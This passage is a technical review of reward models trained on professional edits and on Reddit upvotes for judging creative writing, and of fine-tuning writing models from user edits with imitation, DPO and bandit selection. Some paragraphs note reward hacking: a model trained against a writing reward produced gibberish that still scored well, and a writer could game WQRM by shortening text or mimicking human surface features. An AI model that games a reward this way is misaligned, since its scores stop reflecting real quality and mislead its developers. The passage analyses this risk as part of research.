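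A more basic objection is that a model can do well on the benchmark by detecting machine text instead of judging quality. Pangram, a machine-text detector with no training on quality, beat every general language model. It scored 100% on Synthetic Mirror and close to 50% on Style Mimic and LM Arena, where both texts come from people or both from machines. Each Art or Artifice prompt has one human story and three machine stories, so half of the six possible pairs include the human story, although the paper gives the share as a quarter. A detector that gets those pairs right and guesses on the rest would score 75%, and Pangram scored 72.6%.

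WQRM could have learned the same shortcut. Every training pair sets a machine draft against a version that a person has partly rewritten, so signs of machine authorship reliably identify the draft. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote most of the drafts in LAMP as well as the machine half of Synthetic Mirror. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) met a related problem when they trained reward models on human stories paired directly with machine ones. The models learned the task quickly but then judged stories poorly, which the researchers attribute partly to surface differences between the two kinds of text. Edit pairs reduce this risk because the two versions share most of their words, but every remaining difference is still a human change to machine text.

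There is some evidence that WQRM learned more than how to detect machine text. On LAMP-test, where all three versions began as machine text, it beat Pangram by 16 points. Its 72.6% accuracy is also better than it looks, because the writers often disagreed. Their Kendall's W of 0.505 corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.26 between pairs of writers, so two writers would agree on which of two versions is better roughly six times in ten. Even a model that always picked the version most writers prefer would then match a majority of three writers only about 80 to 90% of the time. In a separate test, nine professional writers tended to prefer the machine-written revisions that WQRM scored higher.

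Style Mimic is the best test of whether WQRM can distinguish better human writing from worse, since people wrote both paragraphs in each pair. The encoder's 67.3% is above chance, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way for 150 pairs. But GPT-4o with five examples scored the same, and o3 slightly higher, so a model can reach this accuracy without training on edits. Training on edits doesn't guarantee it either. The Llama model trained on the same comparisons got 88.1% on Synthetic Mirror, where it usually scored human text above machine text, but 35.6% on Style Mimic, where it usually scored the students' imitations above the originals. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that LAMP alone doesn't fully teach a model to reward better human writing.

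An outside test suggests that WQRM, which is trained on edits, tracks local faults better than it predicts a reader's overall verdict. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared WQRM's scores with the judgments of annotators, who marked faulty spans and decided whether each text was "slop", a common name for low-quality AI writing. The two judgments can differ because a text can have several weak phrases without striking a reader as slop. For news articles, lower scores had a correlation of 0.48 with the number of marked spans but only 0.25 with the overall verdict. Both correlations were below 0.2 for a second collection, MS MARCO.

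On LM Arena, WQRM did no better than guessing. This may be partly because visitors judge whether an answer did what they asked, and the encoder never sees the request. The missing request can't fully explain the result, though, because o3 saw the requests and still reached only 59.6%. Chakrabarty and colleagues suspect that the votes are noisy and reflect a wider range of tastes than the experts' judgments.

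### What the rationales added

Rationales greatly improved the Llama models. The pairwise model rose from 57.6% to 70.2% when trained with rationales in its input, and to 67.3% when trained to write them. The combined pairwise and scalar model gained less, rising from 60.6% to 69.4% and 68.9%, respectively.

The gain was uneven, though. The pairwise model with rationales in the input gained 35 points of accuracy on Art or Artifice and 12 on Synthetic Mirror, which together account for three quarters of the improvement. It gained only 3 points on LAMP-test, the closest match to the training data, and was still below chance on Style Mimic, at 43.0%. The rationales may have helped the model detect faults that also occur in longer stories, but Art or Artifice has too few prompts to give much support to any explanation.

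Surprisingly, including rationales in the input helped. In the published pairwise example, the rationale begins by describing the second paragraph as more concise and direct, which reveals the answer. A model trained this way could have learned to copy the verdict from the rationale and then failed at test time, when no rationale was provided. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations made models less dependent on misleading cues, but they don't test whether this happened here.

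The small encoder used no rationales and still beat every Llama model. The researchers suggest that the training method or the loss may have limited Llama's performance, and both explanations are plausible. Training could adjust all the encoder's weights, and its squared-error loss accounted for how far apart two scores were. Llama's scalar model treated each score as a separate word and reached only 47.9% overall. The comparison therefore shows that reasons mattered less than the choice of architecture and loss, not that they are useless to a reward model. A fairer test would give the same model the same comparisons with and without reasons written by the editors themselves.

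### Learning from votes on whole stories

LAMP has a small number of expensive judgments about short passages. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses cheap judgments about complete short stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in answer to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. All the stories in a comparison answer the same prompt. The stories are meant to be human-written, so detecting machine-written text doesn't help a reward model predict which one readers preferred.

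Upvotes are a poor measure of quality because earlier posts have more time to collect them, so Fein and colleagues kept a pair only if the story with more upvotes was posted later. They also required at least ten upvotes per story and a clear gap between the two totals. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The test stories averaged about 550 words.

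Careful filtering improved accuracy more than additional data did. Models trained on 395,000 and 1.03 million less carefully filtered pairs levelled off at 65% to 70% accuracy, and without the length correction the model mostly picked the longer story. A Bradley-Terry model with 8 billion parameters reached 78% when trained on the filtered pairs, compared with 73% for the best untrained judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

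Unlike WQRM's Llama models, the LitBench models got worse with rationales. A model trained to give only its verdict matched the Bradley-Terry model at 78%, but one trained to also write rationales taken from GPT-4.1 reached only 72%. *Beyond Correctness* reports the reverse on its own benchmark, with 81.8% for reward models that reason before answering and 52.7% for standard ones. Neither the WQRM nor the LitBench rationales came from the people who made the judgments, so a model trained on them may be learning another model's guess at the reasons, which in LitBench means a guess at why hundreds of readers liked a story.

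One pair shows how readers' votes differ from an editor's corrections. The prompt asks for a story with a twist in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a woman draws back velvet curtains and sings to thunderous applause. The joke works because the reader learns that she is in the shower only in the last sentence, when she reaches for the shampoo. The story slips between past and present tense, which LAMP's writers would have marked as a fault. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist or surprising humour, while losers tended to be dry or confusing. Grammatical errors were not typical of the losers.

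This is the background to their objection to WQRM. They describe local expert edits as "well-suited to stylistic revision but not story-level preference judgments". The claim is plausible, because an editor who has to repair a paragraph sentence by sentence cannot record problems with the whole story, such as an ending that comes too early.

Fein and colleagues tested their best model, trained on Reddit upvotes, on WQ, and the results show how little this training has in common with training on edits. The model scored 50.2% on Synthetic Mirror, 47.8% on LAMP-test and 47.2% on Art or Artifice, all close to guessing, and 53.8% on LM Arena. It couldn't distinguish professional edits from the drafts they improved. It did well only on Style Mimic, where it scored 66.8%, almost exactly the same as WQRM, so upvotes and edits apparently both teach a model something about good human prose, and about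 equally.

But these results don't establish the objection, because they show only that training on votes about stories doesn't teach a model to recognize good edits. The objection is the reverse, that training on edits doesn't teach a model to judge stories, and Fein and colleagues don't report WQRM's accuracy on LitBench. WQRM did far better than the LitBench model on Art or Artifice, the only WQ set made up entirely of complete stories, but half of those pairs can be solved by recognizing which story a human wrote. If WQRM got all of that half right, its 80.6% accuracy implies about 61% on the 36 pairs of machine stories, and 36 pairs are too few to rule out luck.

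*StoryAlign* provides a more direct test. Xia and colleagues gave reward models four stories written from the same premise and checked whether the models scored the preferred one highest. WQRM did so 24.0% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Its accuracy was highest (31.1%) when fluency set the preferred story apart and lowest (16.6%) when coherence did, as one would expect from a model trained on line edits. However, the test puts WQRM at a disadvantage because most of the stories are machine-written and other language models voted on the labels before people checked them. GPT-4o, which scored 66.3%, may have benefited from having similar preferences to those models. Several general reward models also scored below 25%, so edit-based training can't be the only cause of such failures.

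WQRM was also used outside the length range it was built for, since LAMP's paragraphs run from 150 to 400 words. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) avoids this problem by scoring only passages of that length.

LitBench's reward model also has difficulty with new material. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used the reward model to pick the best and worst story for each prompt. When 46 people compared these pairs, with 10 to 13 judging each one, they preferred the story the model had ranked best only 56.4% of the time. The difference between the best and worst of 64 stories ought to be easy to see, so the model's 78% accuracy on Reddit stories overstates how well it would guide a language model's writing. Votes on complete stories cover more than a paragraph edit does, but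 they don't identify which of a story's many features earned them.

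## Using the edit-trained reward to revise and measure drafts

WQRM's task is easier when it compares revisions of the same paragraph, because they differ mainly in wording and sentence structure, as LAMP's drafts and edited versions do. A developer can have a language model revise a draft several times and use WQRM to pick the best revision. The result can't be better than the best revision the model produces, so it depends on how well the model edits.

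### Finding and rewriting faulty spans

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested models as editors in 2024, before they trained a reward model. In a detection prompt, they gave the model 2, 5 or 25 examples of writers' markings and asked it to list the faulty spans in a new paragraph, each with one of LAMP's seven labels. In a rewriting prompt, they then defined one fault, gave 25 examples of how writers had repaired it, and asked for a replacement for a single span. A final step put all the replacements into the paragraph. The examples came from 146 LAMP paragraphs, and the tests used the others.

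The best detectors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, reached a span precision of 0.46, compared with 0.57 between writers. Five examples worked slightly better than two, but 25 didn't help further, and Llama's precision fell from 0.45 to 0.38. When the label also had to match, Claude and Llama reached 0.21, close to the writers' 0.23. Precision penalizes a model for marking text that the writer left alone, which the researchers wanted because models tend to mark too much. It doesn't penalize a model for missing faults, so a model that marked only the worst phrase in each paragraph could score well.

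Twelve writers ranked 200 sets of texts, each containing a LAMP draft, a human edit of it and an automatic revision made with these prompts. The model that wrote the draft also revised it, finding the faulty spans itself in half of the sets and working from spans a writer had marked in the other half. On a scale from 1 (best) to 3 (worst), the human edits had a mean rank of about 1.5, the models' edits 1.99 and the drafts about 2.5. The difference between the models' edits and the drafts was far too large to be due to chance.

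The models' edits had the same mean rank, 1.99, whether a writer or the model had found the faults. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is rewriting rather than detecting faults. The ranks are weak evidence, because a version that usually places between a good edit and a poor draft will average about 2 even if it improves a great deal. No writer compared the two kinds of model edit directly. The researchers had tried sets of four, which would have allowed this comparison, but participants found it hard to separate second place from third.

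The edits themselves give better support. Models did best on purple prose, which often needs only a plainer paraphrase. One model changed "confusion clouded his understanding like the haze hanging over the park" to "he remained confused". They also learned to cut explanations added after a comma at the end of a sentence. They did worst when a passage lacked detail. Asked to be more specific about a man who embodied a city's frustrations, a model gave him eyes like "a deep well of anger and desperation" and a face like a map of the city's corruption.

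In another draft, a woman's irritation at a noise turns into a strange calm. The writer added that the noise "just meant that she wasn't the only one awake at this hour", which explains the calm. The model wrote that the repetitive thumping lulled her into a trance, which only describes the calm at greater length. A better detector would not have helped, since the model already had the right span.

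### Twenty revisions and one choice

For the reward-model study, Chakrabarty and colleagues replaced the two prompts with fine-tuning, which is more efficient to run. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the edit traces in LAMP's training set. Each example starts with a draft, followed by the writer's edits in three parts:

1. **Detect:** a list of the faulty spans, each with its label.
2. **Rewrite:** each span again, followed by the writer's replacement.
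3. **Execute:** the whole paragraph with every replacement in place.

A language model writes from left to right, so it has already named the span and the fault when it writes the replacement. The trained model also inherits the writers' taste, including its lapses. In one example, a couple watch an ultrasound scan in a dim room filled with "the soft hum of machinery". In the replacement, the hum fills the room "with an unfamiliar yet gentle melody", a phrase many editors would cut.

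To test whether WQRM could choose well among such revisions, the researchers generated 100 drafts, half with GPT-4o and half with Llama, from 90 instructions for fiction, non-fiction and product marketing. The fine-tuned version of the model that wrote each draft then wrote 20 revisions of it. The researchers discarded any revision that WQRM scored below its draft, then took the highest-scoring revision and a random one from those that remained.

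One published example shows how a draft, a random revision and a selected revision can differ. In the draft, which WQRM scored at 3.3, the narrator recalls giving a first novel to their father, who predicts literary greatness. The narrator says dreams are "crowded with voices", but "his was the one that guided me". The random revision changes the first half to "Dreams can be hostile to our hopes" and leaves the second half alone, so "his" seems to refer to a dream instead of a voice. Replacing one span at a time easily causes this kind of error. WQRM still scored the random revision at 4.4, and the writers also preferred it to the draft. The selected revision, which scored 6.8, drops the dreams and has "his voice led me quietly out of it".

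### What nine writers preferred

Nine professional writers, recruited through mailing lists of leading MFA programmes, ranked the three versions by overall quality. Three writers judged each set, which gave 300 rankings. The table compares their mean ranks with those from the earlier study.

| Study | Unedited draft | Model's revision | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted editor, model finds the faults | 2.55 | 1.99 | 1.47 (writer's edit) |
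| Prompted editor, writer marks the faults | 2.47 | 1.99 | 1.53 (writer's edit) |
| Fine-tuned editor with WQRM | 2.26 | 2.09 (random revision) | 1.58 (WQRM's choice) |

A version's mean rank is one more than the average number of versions placed above it. WQRM's choice had 0.58 rivals above it on average, out of two, so it beat a given rival about 71% of the time. (The three means in the last row add up to 5.93, where strict rankings would give 6, so there may have been some ties.)

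Most of the improvement in this test came from selecting revisions with WQRM, since the random revision did little better than the draft. If the selected revision beat the draft at least as often as it beat the random revision, as seems likely, these means imply that the random revision beat the draft in fewer than 60% of rankings. That is a small gain for an editor trained on a thousand professionally edited paragraphs. It would probably have been even smaller if the researchers had drawn the random revision before using WQRM to remove the low-scoring ones.

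By the same arithmetic, the prompted editor that found the faults itself beat the draft somewhere between 55% and about 78% of the time. The drafts, judges and rival versions were different, so this doesn't show that the prompts worked better than fine-tuning, but the rankings give no reason to think fine-tuning improved the edits.

WQRM's choice ranked first on average for both models and in all three kinds of writing. Its lead was clearer in fiction and for GPT-4o's drafts. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute these differences to WQRM's training data, which they say was mostly fiction and contained nothing written by Llama. The explanation for fiction is plausible, but LAMP contains 296 Llama drafts, according to their earlier paper. Perhaps the fine-tuned Llama wrote weaker or less varied revisions, which would limit how much any selector could help.

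Length may also have affected the results. The draft about the father's prediction is about 275 words long, the random revision 245 and WQRM's choice 175. Writers who edited LAMP deleted more often than they inserted, so a reward model trained on their work could learn to score shorter versions higher. The interface for the earlier rankings included an instruction to ignore length. Chakrabarty and colleagues report no check on length for the test with nine writers. A simple check would be to have WQRM choose among revisions of equal length.

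The set of three also included no human edit, so the test shows that selection improves on an unselected revision, but not how close the selected revision comes to an editor's. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the output as nowhere near expert quality.

### How much a difference in score means

WQRM and the writer preferred the same text in 66% of comparisons, and in 72.2% when WQRM's scores for the two texts differed by more than one point. The 66% figure adds little to the mean ranks, because both summarize the same 300 rankings. The filter and the selection ensured that WQRM ranked its choice first and the draft last in every set.

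An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time when the gap in score was half a point or less, but 80% of the time when it was above 3 points. Agreement with the majority of the three writers was higher. Within a set of revisions, WQRM is therefore well calibrated in the sense that a larger gap reliably means a better chance of agreement. That chance is still lower than the Bradley-Terry model implies for the same gap, since a lead of three points in that model would mean 95% agreement.

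The 66% agreement rate is better than it sounds, because LAMP's judges had earlier agreed with one another only about six times in ten on which of two versions was better. If the nine writers were similarly divided, WQRM predicted a writer's preference about as well as another writer would have. But the pairs with the widest gaps must mostly be a poor draft and its best revision, the easiest comparison to get right.

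Chakrabarty and colleagues also applied the writers' edits to drafts from LAMP's test set one at a time, scoring the paragraph with WQRM after each edit. The median score rose by 0.2 per edit, although WQRM had been trained only on paragraphs with all of the edits or none. At that rate, eight edits, the average for a paragraph, would add about 1.6 points.

This sensitivity has limited practical use. A gain of 0.2 falls in the range where a writer agrees with WQRM only 55% of the time, so an editor can't use the score to judge whether one particular change was worth making. The cause of the gain is also ambiguous. Each edit replaces machine wording with a person's, so a score that only measured how human the text looks might rise in the same steps. The ranking test avoids this problem because models wrote every version in it.

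The same caution applies to comparing collections of text with WQRM. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* split news articles into paragraphs before scoring them, to match the length of WQRM's training texts. Most of its scores, for both news and web passages, lay between 5.5 and 7.5. Two texts in this range will often differ by less than a point, which is too little to rank them with confidence. Averages over hundreds of texts are more dependable, if WQRM's errors don't favour one group.

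### Prompts with little and with much detail

The comparison between less and more detailed prompts depends on this proviso. Chakrabarty and colleagues took 50 paragraphs from Style Mimic, all by prize-winning authors, and wrote a short and a long prompt for each. For one paragraph, the short prompt describes a family Christmas with a father's new family and a daughter's excuse to stay behind. The long one includes a gift of cash, an invitation to Disney World, two upset half-sisters and a daughter who feels she must uphold her dead mother's memory. The long prompts were between half and three quarters as long as the paragraphs themselves.

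The long prompts raised the newest models' median score to about 7.0, still well below the MFA students' 8.6 and the original authors' 8.9. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that language models remain far behind trained writers even when someone else supplies the content.

The lead of the human writers may come partly from the 180 human-written paragraphs with which the researchers had retrained WQRM for this test. The 100 by five prize-winning authors all had an assigned score of 10, and the 80 by MFA students all had 7.5. Nobody had rated these paragraphs individually. The average of the 180 assigned scores is

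$$\frac{100\times 10+80\times 7.5}{180}\approx 8.9.$$

WQRM is trained to minimize squared error, so its best single score for texts it can't tell apart is their average. If the retrained model could recognize unedited human prose but couldn't tell authors from students, it would score all of it at about 8.9. The median scores in the test were 8.9 for the authors and 8.6 for the students. The students had been imitating the authors, which could also have raised their scores above 7.5. But a model that had learned only to give human prose a high score would produce similar results.

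The five authors also appear in Style Mimic, and Chakrabarty and colleagues don't report whether any paragraphs were in both the added training data and the test. They take WQRM's high scores on all 50 paragraphs, with only five authors in the added data, as evidence that it generalizes. It does generalize, but possibly by relying on signs of human authorship. A reward model that relies on those signs can judge quality badly. The one that Xia and colleagues first trained on human-written stories picked the best of four stories less than 30% of the time. They then got usable training pairs by having a language model damage the human stories, for instance by changing a character's motives or breaking the chain of causes, so that the better and worse versions described much the same events.

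The added paragraphs can't account for the whole lead, because WQRM already scored authors' paragraphs above machine versions of the same content in 99.8% of comparisons on Synthetic Mirror before the retraining. But the added paragraphs could well have widened the gap, and they make the students' closeness to the authors hard to interpret. Scoring the same texts with the original WQRM would show how much the retraining changed the results. A blind ranking by writers would be better, since it wouldn't depend on WQRM.

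The finding that detailed prompts help is better supported, because it comes from comparing machine texts with each other. But a prompt more than half as long as the answer contains much of what the author invented. A higher score then shows that a model can write up good material acceptably, but not whether it could have invented that material.

### Choosing among twenty and training against the reward

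Selecting one of 20 revisions puts little optimization pressure on a reward model, because it can make a text at most 20 times more likely, however wrong the score is. Suppose WQRM gives an absurdly high score to some nonsense that the editor writes once in a million attempts. The selector can pick it only if it appears among the 20 candidates, so a reader will see it at most once in 50,000 requests.

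The KL divergence from the editor's own distribution is correspondingly small. Let u be the share of the editor's possible revisions that a given revision outscores. Choosing the best of N multiplies that revision's probability by N·u^(N−1), and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected revisions gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log\!\left(N u^{N-1}\right)du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

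For N = 20 this is about 2.0, and for N = 400 it is only about 5.0. The formula assumes that no two revisions have the same score.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because each update changes the model that writes the next batch of texts. If ten updates each double the probability of a rewarded quirk, the quirk becomes about a thousand times more likely. A penalty for drift slows this down but doesn't rule it out. Jia and colleagues saw the result when they trained a model against a scalar reward for writing. In early runs, its answers turned into gibberish but still scored unusually well on the benchmark WritingBench. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, which trains models against lists of written criteria, the baseline methods stop improving or collapse within a few hundred steps.

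Choosing the highest-scoring of 20 revisions can still favor one that WQRM overrates. If all 20 were equally good and WQRM's errors followed a normal distribution, the top score would on average be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean by luck alone. Part of the selected revision's lead is therefore error, which may be one reason the writers often disagreed with WQRM. Low selection pressure doesn't guarantee a useful choice either. When the LitBench reward model chose among 64 new stories, readers could barely tell its best pick from its worst. WQRM may have done better because its candidates were revisions of one draft and differed in the ways it had learned to judge.

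Nobody appears to have published a run that trains a writing model against WQRM, so we don't know whether the reward would remain reliable under that training. Later researchers have used it to score finished text, as in the study of slop and the comparison of uncertainty in professional and machine writing. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses several reward signals, including one for how actionable the output is, but it trains a model to write feedback on stories rather than the stories themselves. We can therefore infer little from its success about whether a reward such as WQRM could guide a model that writes prose.

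A writer might exploit WQRM by cutting a paragraph short or imitating the surface of human prose. The request isn't part of the input to WQRM's encoder, so a writer trained only on its score would not be penalized for going off topic. *RLMR* reports a related problem. Readers were less satisfied with the content and instruction-following of a model trained only on a writing reward than with those of models whose reward also checked whether they followed instructions.

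Li and colleagues argue that standard reinforcement learning could already train superhuman writers if reward models were good enough. For each writing task, they propose searching for a rubric, or list of criteria, on which expert texts score as far as possible above current models' texts. They tested this on stories, academic papers and Wikipedia articles. The resulting rubric could still reward mere signs of human authorship, as WQRM may have done with the 180 added paragraphs. But a person can read a rubric and remove any criterion unrelated to good writing, which nobody can do with an encoder's weights.

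## Training the writing model directly on edits

Edits can also train a model to write better first drafts. The fine-tuned editors in the WQRM study learned to repair an existing paragraph, whereas a model trained this way sees only the request and learns to write something closer to what an editor would have made of its draft. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) studies the records that writing assistants collect when people correct drafts for their own use. Each record holds a context x (the request and any accompanying material), the model's draft y and the user's edited version y′.

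The model can learn from one such record to imitate the edited text, prefer it to the draft, or minimize the amount of editing its drafts need.

### Imitation, preference and cost

Imitation is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the edited texts:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log \pi(y'_i\mid x_i).$$

Training the writing model directly on edits treats every edited text as a good answer. If the editor fixed the clichés and left a muddled middle section alone, the model learns to write muddled middle sections. More data of the same kind won't help, because the model is already copying the editor correctly.

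Misra and colleagues analyze an editor who turns any draft into the best possible text with probability at least γ in a single pass. They show that a model that perfectly imitates the edited texts is at most 1 − γ times as far from the ideal policy as the original model was. (The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of texts.) With γ at one half, at most half the distance remains. With γ at 0.05, up to 95% of it may remain. Developers could collect edits of the retrained model's drafts and train again, but with γ at 0.05 it could take 14 rounds to halve the distance, and LAMP contains only one round of edits.

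Preference learning assumes only that the edited text is better than the draft. DPO, with the edited text as the chosen one and the draft as the rejected one, then maximizes the average

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(h(x_i,y'_i)-h(x_i,y_i)\big),\qquad h(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

A half-repaired draft does less harm in a preference pair, since it is still better than the original. But the pair doesn't show how good either text is. An edit that raises a paragraph from 3 to 4 out of 10 gets the same label as one that raises it from 3 to 9. DPO's guarantee also depends on coverage, which requires the recorded pairs to resemble the texts the trained model will write.

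The cost rule starts from the edit distance between draft and edited version, c_i = Δ(y_i, y′_i). A cost model f learns to predict this number from the context and the draft, by minimizing the squared error. Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy whose drafts have a low predicted cost:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[f(x,y)+\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

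Unlike a preference label, the cost measures how much an editor changed a draft. But the cost model is trained only on costs for the original model's drafts. Nobody edited the edited versions again, so there are no recorded costs for the texts that the policy should learn to write, and the cost model may predict a low cost for text that an editor would change heavily. Misra and colleagues guard against this in their analysis with a pessimistic cost, the highest prediction among all the cost functions that fit the data about equally well. They call it impractical to compute in general, and their experiments do not include the cost rule.

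### When an edit implies a preference

DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which describes a judge comparing two texts. An editor compares nothing and simply changes one text into another. To connect the two, Misra and colleagues assume a balance equation. Let q(y′ | x, y) be the probability that the editor turns y into y′, and let π* be the ideal policy, which minimizes the average edit cost c plus the usual penalty for drift. Then

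$$\frac{q(y'\mid x,y)}{q(y\mid x,y')}=\frac{\pi^*(y'\mid x)}{\pi^*(y\mid x)},\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{-c(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the ideal policy writes version B three times as often as version A, the editor must be three times as likely to change A into B as to change B into A.

The Bradley-Terry formula follows in a few steps. A pair of texts can enter the data in two ways: the model writes y and the editor changes it to y′, or the model writes y′ and the editor changes it to y. The probability that y′ is the edited version is therefore

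$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,q(y'\mid y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,q(y'\mid y)+\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y')\,q(y\mid y')},$$

leaving out x for brevity. The balance equation lets us replace q(y′ | y) and q(y | y′) with π*(y′) and π*(y). After we substitute the formula for π*, both terms contain π_ref(y)·π_ref(y′), which cancels and leaves

$$P(y'\succ y)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{c(y)-c(y')}{\beta}\right).$$

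In this analysis, even the preference rule defines quality by how much further editing a text needs, so texts that need less rank higher.

A real editor would quickly violate the balance equation. A language model gives every text some probability, and edit costs are bounded, so π* is never zero. The equation therefore requires an editor who sometimes cuts "like the lines on a well-worn map" to also sometimes add it to a text that lacks it, but professional editors mostly make changes they would not reverse. A pool of editors who disagree may come closer to satisfying the equation than one editor with settled taste, since one may restore what another removes.

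The equation also makes the editor's behaviour depend on the model. Because π* contains π_ref, switching to a model that writes the cliché a tenth as often changes the right-hand side of the equation, even though the editor's habits stay the same. The paper's example of an editor who satisfies the equation proves that the assumption is consistent, but unlike any real editor, this one ignores the draft and chooses from a fixed list of texts, favouring the best one.

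Despite these violations, DPO can still be useful on edits because the edited text is usually the better one. But the learned scores are no longer guaranteed to reflect real differences in quality. If an editor always makes a change and never reverses it, the best fit to that pair is an infinite gap in score, and only the training settings determine where the gap stops growing.

### Where the signal begins in an edit pair

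One of LAMP's small edits shows which words DPO learns from. The edit changes "The first snowflakes began to drift down" to "The first snowflakes drifted down". A language model's probability for a text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it, a factorization that *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses to decompose DPO. The logarithm of the product is a sum, so we can compare the two versions word by word, treating each word as one token.

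"The first snowflakes" opens both versions. Each of these words follows the same text in both, so its probability is the same, and the terms cancel when DPO subtracts one version's score from the other's. The learning signal starts at the fourth word, where the edit begins. The probabilities below are invented to show what one training update might do.

| Version | Word | Before | After | Change in log-probability |
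|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | drifted | 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.69 |
| Edited | down | 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.10 |
| Draft | began | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.69 |
| Draft | to | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Draft | drift | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Draft | down | 0.40 | 0.36 | −0.11 |

The edited version has gained 0.79 and the draft has lost 0.80, a gap of about 1.59. With β = 0.1, DPO's implied probability that the edited version is better rises from 50% to 54%.

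The word "down" ends both versions, but it doesn't cancel, because a model's prediction depends on all the preceding words, and "down" follows "drifted" in one version and "began to drift" in the other. It accounts for about an eighth of the gap, although the editor didn't change it. Some of this difference may be useful, since a good edit can make the following words fit better. But when the first edit to a 200-word paragraph is in its opening sentence, nearly all the words the editor kept come after it, and their small differences can add up to a lot of noise.

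Nothing in the loss keeps up the probability of opening words that both versions share, such as "The first snowflakes", because any fall affects both versions equally. *GAW-PO* (2026) notes that the chosen text's probability falls under DPO particularly when the two texts differ in only a few tokens, as most edit pairs do. To counter this, it weights tokens according to how updates on the rejected text interact with updates on the chosen text.

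A simpler option for edits is to compare only the changed spans. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) gives such a DPO loss for reasoning tasks. The context is the text before the error, the chosen continuation is the editor's replacement, and the rejected continuation is the model's original span. The paper leaves a systematic comparison with its own imitation loss to future work. LAMP's edit traces contain the spans and replacements required for this loss. Leaving out the words after the edit would remove their noise, but also any information about how well the replacement suits them.

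### Tests with simulated users

The tasks in the experiments come from an earlier paper, *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, by Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024; a different Gao from the one who measured over-optimization). Their method did not change the model's weights. After each edit, a language model wrote a short description of the preference behind it, such as a liking for bullet points, and the system retrieved the descriptions from similar past requests when it wrote the next draft. A person can read and correct these descriptions. Over 200 rounds, the method reduced total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with no learning. GPT-4 simulated the user. It first had to decide whether a draft needed editing, because without that step it edited even drafts that already met the preference.

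Misra and colleagues kept the two tasks but trained the model's weights. Each task draws on four types of source document, and each type has a user preference, such as "structured, straight to the points, respectful, professional greeting and closing". The writing model, Llama 3.1 8B, receives neither the preference nor the document type. Qwen 3 32B acts as the user and edits each draft to fit the preference.

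The training data was 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each of two kinds of user. A strong user applies every part of the hidden preference, while a weak user applies a random selection of its parts, leaving drafts only partly corrected. The final test always used the strong user, on 200 drafts. The table gives the average edit distance in words, divided by draft length, so lower is better. The last column shows how far each method fell behind the best one in its worst setting.

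| Method | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak | Worst gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.87 |
| Imitation and DPO in one loss | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Choosing among trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

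As the analysis predicts, imitation nearly halved the cost of summaries when it learned from the strong user and hardly changed it when it learned from the weak one. DPO did equally well on emails with either user, which also fits the analysis, but on summaries from the strong user it did worse than no training. This may be partly because the DPO models tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit, although the researchers cut off the repetition before scoring. The researchers also chose each method's settings by the probability it gave to held-out edited texts, a criterion that suits imitation better than DPO.

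Adding the two losses worked far better on summaries than using either alone. A plausible explanation is that the probability of the edited text falls under DPO alone, and the imitation term prevents this. On emails from the weak user, however, training with the combined loss barely helped.

The last method trains all three models and decides between them during use. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines, and applies an upper-confidence-bound rule. After trying each model once, it picks in round t the one with the lowest value of

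$$\frac{C(\pi)}{N(\pi)}-\alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N(\pi)}},$$

where N is the number of times it has used the model and C the total cost of the edits to that model's drafts. The subtracted term favours models with little evidence behind them. With α at 150, as in the experiments, suppose that by round 100 one model has averaged 50 edits over 60 drafts and another 70 edits over 20. Their values are about 8 and −2, so the rule tries the apparently worse model again in case it was unlucky.

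Misra and colleagues favour this method because it had the smallest worst-case gap, but its lead over the combined loss was only 0.003, well within the variation between runs, and the combined loss was better in three of the four settings. Results were similar when Llama 3.3 70B replaced Qwen as the user in the final test. Choosing among models does give some protection against picking the wrong one, but the user gets worse drafts while the rule explores.

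### What simulated users leave out

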